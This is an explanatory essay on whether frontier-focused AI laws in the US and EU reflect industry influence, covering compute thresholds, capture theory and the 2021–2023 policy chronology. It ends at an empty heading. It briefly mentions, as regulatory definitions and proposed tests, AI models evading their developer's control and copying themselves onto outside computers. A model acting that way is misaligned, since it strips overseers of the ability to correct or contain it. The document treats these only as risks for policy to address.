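# Does Frontier-Focused AI Regulation Reflect Industry Influence?

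## What is frontier-focused regulation, and what would count as industry influence over it?

Frontier-focused AI regulation imposes duties only or mainly on the developers of the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model (one usable for many tasks) at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Since 2023, a US president, the European Union and three US states have adopted such rules, either alone or as one tier of a wider law, and members of Congress have proposed a national statute. Most of these rules require developers to assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, disclose how they manage that risk and report serious incidents to a public authority.

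Critics and defenders disagree about why lawmakers chose to target frontier models. Critics on the left and the right say that the leading companies steered policy in this direction. Some think the companies wanted to draw attention to hypothetical disasters and away from harms caused by AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and job loss. Others think the companies wanted rules that new competitors could not afford. Defenders answer that frontier models pose dangers that call for their own rules, whoever proposes them. The accusation is usually called "regulatory capture", a term that covers several claims that need different evidence.

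### How lawmakers pick out a frontier model

Defining frontier models as the best models of the day is awkward in a statute, because a developer needs to know before training a model whether the law will apply to it. Lawmakers have mostly settled on training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

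California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, follows the usual pattern by defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training through rewards) or other material modification. "Foundation model" is close in meaning to "general-purpose AI model". The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses "foundation model" for a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

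Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. For language models there is a standard estimate, which Kaplan and colleagues popularised in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into producing the model's prediction, and about four more into working out how the parameter should change.

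Take a model with 400 billion parameters and a training run of 15 trillion tokens, figures close to those that Meta published in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10²⁶. European law would presume that this model belongs in its strictest tier, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would not cover it. To cross the American threshold, the developer would need to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 42 trillion tokens, or use a further 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in later training. The formula is approximate. In a "mixture of experts" model, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, N must be the number active for each token, which may be a small fraction of the total.

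Most of the American instruments add a test of the company's size. The Illinois law covers every developer of a frontier model, but several of the more onerous duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The federal FRONTIER Act would count spending as well. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, its "large" tier begins at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI-related development spending over three years, and its "very large" tier at $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in spending. A young laboratory with $200 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in AI spending that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would avoid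 those heavier duties in Illinois but meet both conditions for the federal bill's "large" tier. Whether a well-funded newcomer has the same duties as an established company therefore depends on how the drafters measure size.

A fixed number also drifts away from the thing it was meant to describe. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will not be at the frontier of 2030 in any ordinary sense. The opposite error is possible too, and California's legislators acknowledged it. Their findings, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), allow that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need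 further legislation. (How well compute tracks danger is a separate question about the merits.)

Under the federal bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise them by regulation, but lowering them would take an act of Congress. Companies that lobbied the agency to change the law's coverage could therefore succeed only in narrowing it.

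### The main laws and bills

The American threshold dates to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

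California's legislature then passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states now share a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The template centres on the safety framework, a developer's published plan for testing its models and for acting when they reach dangerous capabilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that New York also creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's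 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, under a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

The EU AI Act is much broader. It prohibits some uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants, whatever the size of the model. It also sets basic documentation requirements for all providers of general-purpose AI models. Only its additional rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" are frontier-focused. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but the provider can contest this, and the European Commission can include models below that threshold on other grounds.

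| Instrument | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Revenue threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Report large training runs and safety-test results to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Text of the order; McDermott |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | 10²⁵ (presumption) | None | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models against theft and attack | Duties have applied since August 2025 | Text of the Act |
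| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since 1 January 2026 | Goodwin; Broadband Breakfast |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine; Broadband Breakfast |
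| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Duties like California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Latham & Watkins; Morrison Foerster |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Over three years: $50 million plus $1 billion in AI spending ("large"); $5 billion plus $10 billion ("very large") | Transparency and incident reports for all; framework and annual audit for large developers; continuing outside assessment for very large ones | Bill in the House; not law | Rep. Lori Trahan's office |

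The FRONTIER Act goes further than the state laws in two respects. Very large developers would have to retain an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed third-party evaluator that could access unredacted records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

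Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Its original text would override certain state laws (preemption). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand ("floor preemption"). Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full revised text was still to come. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

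The word "catastrophic" has a precise meaning in these American texts. In the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
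- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because of their race, however many people it affects. It also excludes large numbers of small frauds, because no single incident reaches the threshold. Other laws may cover both, but these exclusions help explain why people who work on present harms ask who decided what frontier laws would cover.

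### What "capture" means

Companies influence nearly all legislation that affects them, so influence alone is not grounds for objecting to a law. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, neither a bad law that no company influenced nor a good law that companies helped to write is capture. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold.

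The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He concluded that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Stigler started from the state's powers to tax, fix prices and keep newcomers out of a trade, which private firms lack. A handful of firms can each gain a great deal when the state uses these powers in their favour, so they have good reason to lobby. The cost is spread across millions of consumers, and most of them lose too little to make organising worthwhile. Politicians need votes and money, and they respond to the firms. On this theory, an incumbent (a company already established in its market) will often want more regulation if the rules burden its rivals more. According to Wei and colleagues,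 most people who speak of capture in AI policy have this model in mind.

Later work tied capture less closely to heavy regulation. Ernesto Dal Bó's review article *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them, from a broad one, in which special interests influence state intervention of any kind. The broad sense is the relevant one for AI because most of the rules in question come from legislatures, and in several cases the agency that will apply them has barely begun its work.

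*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, distinguishes the capture that Stigler described, in which firms turn regulation against competitors, from corrosive capture, in which firms weaken or prevent regulation. If companies persuaded the EU to raise its compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ against the public interest, the 400-billion-parameter model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer would save money. That would be corrosive capture, which someone looking only for licences and entry barriers would miss. If the same companies persuaded lawmakers to require an expensive licence for anyone training a model above 10²⁴, they might accept the cost because the licence would hinder smaller firms. That would be capture in Stigler's sense.

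Companies can also exert influence before anyone has drafted a bill, by affecting which problems and remedies lawmakers consider at all. This is usually called agenda-setting. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz disagreed with colleagues who measured power by who won open disputes. They argued that a group also has power if it can confine public debate to issues that do not threaten it. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but then says nothing, so the minutes would show no conflict. Agenda-setting is hard to document because a proposal that nobody made leaves no votes or amendments to study. This lack of evidence should not be treated as a sign that the influence worked, because a claim supported that way could never be shown to be wrong.

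Wei and colleagues classify agenda-setting as one way of shaping the information that reaches policymakers. Companies also lobby, make donations and hire former officials. They may benefit from sharing a background and outlook with their regulators. They can also work through intermediaries such as academics, think tanks and journalists, but this counts as capture only if the intermediaries then change policy.

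Another theory explains why it is so hard to infer motives from alliances. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two sets of supporters. Baptists backed the laws out of religious conviction and gave politicians a respectable public reason to support them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited from the laws because legal shops had to close for a day.

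Bootleggers can do harm even when the Baptists are sincere. Under the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, new coal-fired power stations came to need "scrubbers", devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted a rule that took away the advantage of cleaner western coal. The environmentalists' concern explains well why there was a law, but the coal producers' interest better explains its particular form. Why a rule exists and why it takes a particular form are separate questions for AI regulation too. Safety advocates and AI companies may back the same bill for different reasons, and the companies' support is no evidence that the advocates are insincere or that the danger is imaginary.

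### Carpenter's test

In his own chapter of the 2014 volume, Carpenter complains that writers allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it, and he sets a standard of proof. Anyone who makes the charge should be able to show:

- a stated view of the public interest, specific enough for others to dispute;
- a shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the interest of the industry;
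- action by the industry, with the intention of producing the shift, that could plausibly have produced it.

California's SB 53 shows how much each part requires. When the bill returned to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee in 2025, amendments had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis. The amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and eliminated the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers.

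The shift in this case is documented, unlike in most accusations of capture. Whether it went against the public interest depends on a view about audits that somebody has to state and defend. A person who thinks audits are essential will say it did, while a person who thinks no competent auditors would have existed by 2030 may say it did not. The phrase "opposition concerns" does not identify who objected or show whether their objections influenced legislators more than, say, the fear of another veto. The episode is consistent with corrosive capture, but proving it would require evidence of the letters, the meetings and the order of events.

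The first part of the test is the hardest to apply to AI policy. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and the experts named 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and other goals included competitiveness, fairness, innovation and legal certainty. A law that serves one of these goals may set back another, so two honest observers can agree on every fact about the lobbying and still disagree on whether capture occurred.

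A match between a rule and a company's wishes is not enough to show industry influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites Carpenter for this point. If a company endorses a transparency law on the day the governor signs it, several explanations are possible. Its lobbyists may have written the decisive clauses. The legislators may have wanted the law for their own reasons, and the company may have found it easy to obey because it already published similar documents. The company and the legislators may have listened to the same scientists. Or the company may have seen that the law would pass and preferred to get credit for supporting it.

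Opposition to a bill is equally poor evidence that a company had no influence over it. A company can oppose a bill that passes and still have persuaded legislators to remove the clause it most objected to.

Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture that appear to serve the companies making them, and one of their examples is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An investor in AI start-ups has a financial reason to describe a safety rule as a plot by the market leaders. That description may still be accurate, and it needs to be tested like any other accusation.

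### Four claims behind one accusation

The general charge, that frontier-focused regulation reflects industry influence, contains at least four claims.

The **origin** claim is that industry put frontier models on the agenda, and that lawmakers would otherwise have concentrated on something else. The evidence is mostly about timing. The claim is stronger if officials took up catastrophic risk only after company executives raised it with them, or if the researchers who raised it earlier depended on company money. Evidence that the concern arose independently and reached lawmakers by other routes would weaken it. Even if the concern did come from industry, that would not show it is mistaken.

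A legislature may decide for itself to regulate frontier models but let the companies settle the content of the rules. The best evidence of this is in successive drafts of the bill, along with the companies' letters and proposed amendments. Broadband Breakfast reported that Rebecca Kern, a correspondent at the policy news service The Capitol Forum, said Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. This establishes that the companies were involved, but not which provisions changed, in which direction, or whether the public was worse off as a result.

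**Competition.** This is Stigler's claim that the rules protect incumbents. Dickinson argues more generally that laws aimed at a specific technology tend to entrench the largest firms, because the benefits of shaping those laws are concentrated while the costs are spread widely. Whether this applies to frontier rules depends on who bears the duties. A start-up that adapts someone else's model and never approaches 10²⁶ operations has no direct duty under the American laws in the table. The claim is more plausible for companies just below or just above a threshold. It is also more plausible for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, if a duty assumes that developers still control a model after releasing it.

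**Displacement** is the complaint that frontier rules crowd out other rules. They might do this by using up legislators' limited time and political will, or by giving legislators something to point to when voters ask what they have done about AI. A federal statute might also override state laws directly, through preemption. The first two routes are agenda-setting in Bachrach and Baratz's sense and are hard to prove for the same reason, since one has to estimate what lawmakers would otherwise have passed. Preemption is easier to examine, because a bill's wording determines which state laws it would override.

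Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The content and competition claims are in tension, because rules that companies have weakened until compliance costs almost nothing can hardly keep competitors out. Both can be true only where a duty is light for an incumbent and heavy for a newcomer. In principle, a requirement to publish a framework could be such a duty, since a large company that has already written one would spend little to publish it, while a smaller rival would have to hire people to write one.

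## Who put frontier models on the policy agenda?

Until 2023, most proposals for regulating AI concerned its uses. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified systems by their intended use. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) dealt with discrimination, privacy and automated decisions about individuals. By November 2023, President Biden had set a reporting threshold based on training compute, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration about AI at the "frontier". The origin claim is that the companies brought about this change. If they did, the idea of singling out the most capable models should appear first in their proposals.

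### Proposals from before ChatGPT

The idea of regulating frontier models is older than AI companies' public campaign for it. In December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the economist Anton Korinek called for a regulator of advanced AI in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. Korinek, who worked for a university and a think tank rather than an AI company, was worried that people might lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, later summarised his plan in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The agency would decide which systems were advanced enough to need oversight, for example by their compute or the number of people they affected. It would then require impact assessments and act on the results.

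In 2022 the British government asked for evidence on the country's future computing needs. *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), a submission from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, stressed the risks of advanced systems that depend on large amounts of compute. Another submission, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), urged the government to manage such risks, and the Future of Life Institute later recommended it as a detailed plan for monitoring compute. Two of its co-authors, Jack Clark and Jared Mueller, worked at Anthropic. The government's review disappointed several of these researchers. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues) asked that companies report training runs and perhaps, in future, apply for licences to carry them out. One signatory worked at OpenAI.

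Company employees were early advocates of oversight based on compute, but they worked alongside academics and non-profits, and Korinek had made a similar proposal without them. Few politicians were listening to any of them. Senator Josh Hawley said in May 2023 that the Senate could not have held a hearing on the subject a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) also credits ChatGPT's launch with starting the worldwide debate. Millions of people were using ChatGPT, and that would have drawn legislators' attention to large models whatever OpenAI said about regulation.

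### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The first prominent demand of 2023 came from outside the leading companies. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Kahn (2023) named signatories including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture.

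*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI was unlikely to have requested itself. Some signatories did have commercial reasons to want OpenAI to stop, including Musk, who was setting up a rival called xAI. To support the pause, the letter quotes OpenAI's own remark that future systems might at some point need independent review before training. It also calls for new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm.

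The institute's policy brief followed on 12 April and recommended that developers complete a risk assessment before gaining access to large amounts of compute. Developers of general-purpose systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. The brief also called for outside audits of general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of compute, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing, such as a credit-scoring system that discriminates against some ethnic groups. An advocacy group had therefore publicly proposed most elements of frontier regulation a month before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate, and its plan also covered present harms.

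Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May, with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Altman's proposal for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed that models be required to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves onto outside computers, and that independent experts audit compliance. In his milder written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration".

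The senators heard other options the same morning:

- Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the most dangerous uses, and no new agency. She praised the EU's draft for taking this approach.
- Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines, and an agency that could recall a product.
- Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, raised liability, disclosure, and limits or bans on the riskiest uses.

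Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* presented AI as one more reason to create a regulator with a wider remit, covering digital companies generally.

Most of the senators' own worries were about present or near-term harms: election disinformation, job losses, songwriters' copyright, and the decline of local news. Blumenthal read out a sentence Altman had once written, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that this was not Altman's worst fear. The exchange partly supports the origin claim, because it shows that a senior legislator did not naturally think of AI risk as catastrophic. But the support is limited, because Altman did not press that view on him.

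The senators also had their own views on licensing. Senator Lindsey Graham argued for it with his own analogy to nuclear power stations, which require a permit to build, and grew impatient when Montgomery resisted. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham, Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a licensing scheme could handle such a broad technology. Altman told her that he wanted licensing for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time.

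Altman's access was unusually good. Blumenthal thanked him and Montgomery for meeting privately with senators to help "guide what we're going to do". After the hearing, Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Altman wrote in his statement that he had also discussed AI with the president and vice president that month. Two of the three witnesses came from companies, and Marcus had founded companies himself. Nobody on the panel represented workers, consumers or civil rights groups.

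Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline the same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

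The statement did not commit its signatories to any particular policy. It mentions neither frontier models nor licences, and a supporter of use-based rules or strict liability could have signed it. If it had any effect, it was on how seriously officials took the danger, and the academics' names probably mattered at least as much as the executives' in that.

### The July paper and its authors

The most detailed case for regulating frontier models as a category appeared in July. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They proposed processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards. Licensing was one option for enforcement.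 (Whether the dangers justify separate rules is a question about the merits.)

The paper has 24 authors. The table sorts them by the first employer that each one lists.

| Employer | Authors | Among the six lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 |
| Cohere For AI, research arm of the developer Cohere | 1 | 0 |
| Universities | 6 | 0 |
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 9 | 3 |
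| Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld, a law firm | 2 | 0 |

Seven of the 24 authors, or 29 per cent, worked mainly for AI developers. Two of the university authors also had ties to OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield lists it as an additional affiliation, and Yonadav Shavit was a contractor there when he did the work. Including them, nine authors had ties to AI developers. Three of the six authors who set the paper's direction worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. None of the authors was from Anthropic, but Clark and Mueller gave feedback.

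These figures fit a collaboration between company staff and outside researchers, rather than a company document or an independent academic one. The three lead authors from outside industry were Anderljung, Korinek and Jess Whittlestone, all of whom had argued for oversight of advanced or compute-intensive AI before Altman testified. They brought an existing policy agenda, while the company authors brought technical knowledge and, presumably, a sense of what their employers could accept. An author's listing did not imply that their employer endorsed the paper, and some authors disagreed about how to define a frontier model.

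Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that rules informed by private expertise might favour industry "to the detriment of society", and that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them. To address this, they proposed seeking detailed advice from academia and civil society before putting any of the proposals into effect.

The paper narrowed the proposed focus of regulation to the next generation of models, because it did not consider those then in use to have the severe dangers it described. It also called for urgent action on the risks of current systems, but as a separate task for other rules. The pause letter had set its threshold at GPT-4, and the institute's brief had covered large models and discriminatory credit scoring in one scheme.

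### Governments take up the category

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights (the learned parameters) from theft, and publish what their models could and could not do safely. They also promised to research bias and privacy and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then available.

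Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, sharing good practice and contact with policymakers. Its founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. They launched it within a month of a jointly written paper that used "frontier" in its title. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

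Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October, made part of the July bargain compulsory by requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold was roughly five times the compute of the best-known model at the time. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

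Biden's order included rules for frontier models, but much of it concerned discrimination, workers, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. He based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry. He could not have created a licensing system by decree, because a licensing agency would have needed Congress. Officials also had practical reasons to measure compute. A witness in the Canadian parliament, whose testimony openparliament.ca reproduces, called it the best available measure, though imperfect, because a company that can afford to train a GPT-4 "can afford a little auditing".

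The British case is more suggestive of company influence. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, each in its own sector. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety, and officials chose frontier AI as its subject. This sequence fits company influence, but it also fits influence from Hinton, who had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the danger, and from British researchers who had pressed the government on compute since 2022.

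The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government invited the large American developers, but also IBM, Hugging Face and the French company Mistral, which had their own interests in how far rules should reach. It also invited Chinese officials and companies, academics, safety organisations such as the Center for AI Safety, and a few groups better known for work on present harms, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. Many civil society groups protested that the agenda ignored present harms. The final declaration mentions bias and privacy but emphasises misuse and loss of control of frontier models. Several companies also made a non-binding agreement to let governments test new models before release.

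### From a company's policy to a statute

One practice moved from a company document into law. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of danger, modeled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and matched each level with safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training or hold a model back if its capabilities ran ahead of the safeguards. ARC Evals, a non-profit evaluator now called METR, had helped develop the idea and promoted it to other developers.

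The British government endorsed the practice a month later. It asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and listed "responsible capability scaling" first among its recommended processes. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish such frameworks. Each framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards.

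California made the promise a legal requirement with SB 53 in 2025. Legislators wrote in the bill's findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

| | Anthropic's policy (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | Measures of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
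| Published framework with danger thresholds | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal duty for large developers | Legal duty in Illinois; proposed in the federal bill |
| Stopping when safeguards fall short | Company promised to pause | Companies promised to "in the extreme" | No duty | Federal bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model |
| Outside checks on the company | Its own board approved changes | Companies would explain how they involved outsiders | Developer describes its use of third parties | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028; federal bill would require them too |

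California lawmakers kept the framework and gave it legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers also required developers to report incidents to the state and to consider dangers from models they use only internally, and they added protection for whistleblowers, but they left out the promise to stop. A developer must describe and follow its thresholds and safeguards, but it chooses them itself and may weaken them later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

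The missing promise is good evidence about the content of the law, but it does not show who was responsible. California's legislators had earlier passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. A bill that codified what companies already did was much easier to pass. Voluntary practice can therefore limit a law even if nobody lobbies for the limit, because it gives legislators a version that is tested, familiar and easy to accept.

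In 2023, Marcus, the Future of Life Institute and Altman all asked for scrutiny by independent experts. California's legislature dropped audits from SB 53, but Illinois enacted an audit requirement the following year. Anthropic's first policy had left this kind of check largely to its own board, so frontier regulation was not entirely copied from company practice.

### What the order of events can prove about cause

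The fear of catastrophe predates the approach of regulation, which rules out the crudest version of the origin claim, that companies invented the fear in response. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal later read out. Academics also published books on the danger, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). But an executive may have been sincere in 2015 and still have noticed in 2023 that voicing the same concern made a good impression on senators.

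The chronology better supports the narrower claim that companies and researchers close to them helped decide where the boundary would lie. Altman's licensing proposal, the July paper, the White House commitments and the executive order all covered models more advanced than those on sale. The Future of Life Institute had proposed a stricter boundary and strict liability, and got neither. But a cautious official could have chosen the same boundary independently, because a rule for future models disrupts no existing product and there was little evidence in 2023 that current models could cause a catastrophe.

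Licensing does not fit easily with the view that lawmakers simply adopted what the companies proposed. *AI Regulation*, an essay from Stanford, describes it as one of four dominant American proposals, together with disclosure, registration and auditing. OpenAI and several senators publicly supported it, but none of the American frontier laws includes it. One explanation is that legislators never accepted the idea. Another is that the companies stopped asking for it. Fortune (2025) described Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025 as "worlds away" from his appearance two years before. The dates are compatible with both explanations.

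The industry also had no single position. At the same hearing, OpenAI asked for licences and IBM asked for rules based on how AI is used. If Congress had followed IBM, critics could have cited the transcript as evidence of company influence too. The claim that industry put frontier models on the agenda is therefore better made about particular companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which encountered the argument for frontier rules earliest and had the best access to heads of government.

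Chronology alone is not enough to measure their effect, as the figure of 10²⁶ shows. The figure is in the executive order and in a November 2023 revision of the July paper, whose appendix gives it as an example of where a threshold might lie. That revision came out after Biden had signed the order, so by itself it cannot show that the White House took the number from the paper. An earlier draft with the same figure would prove that the authors had it first, but not that officials copied it. Proving that would require the order's own drafts and correspondence, or candid interviews with its drafters.

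## What have AI companies asked of American lawmakers?

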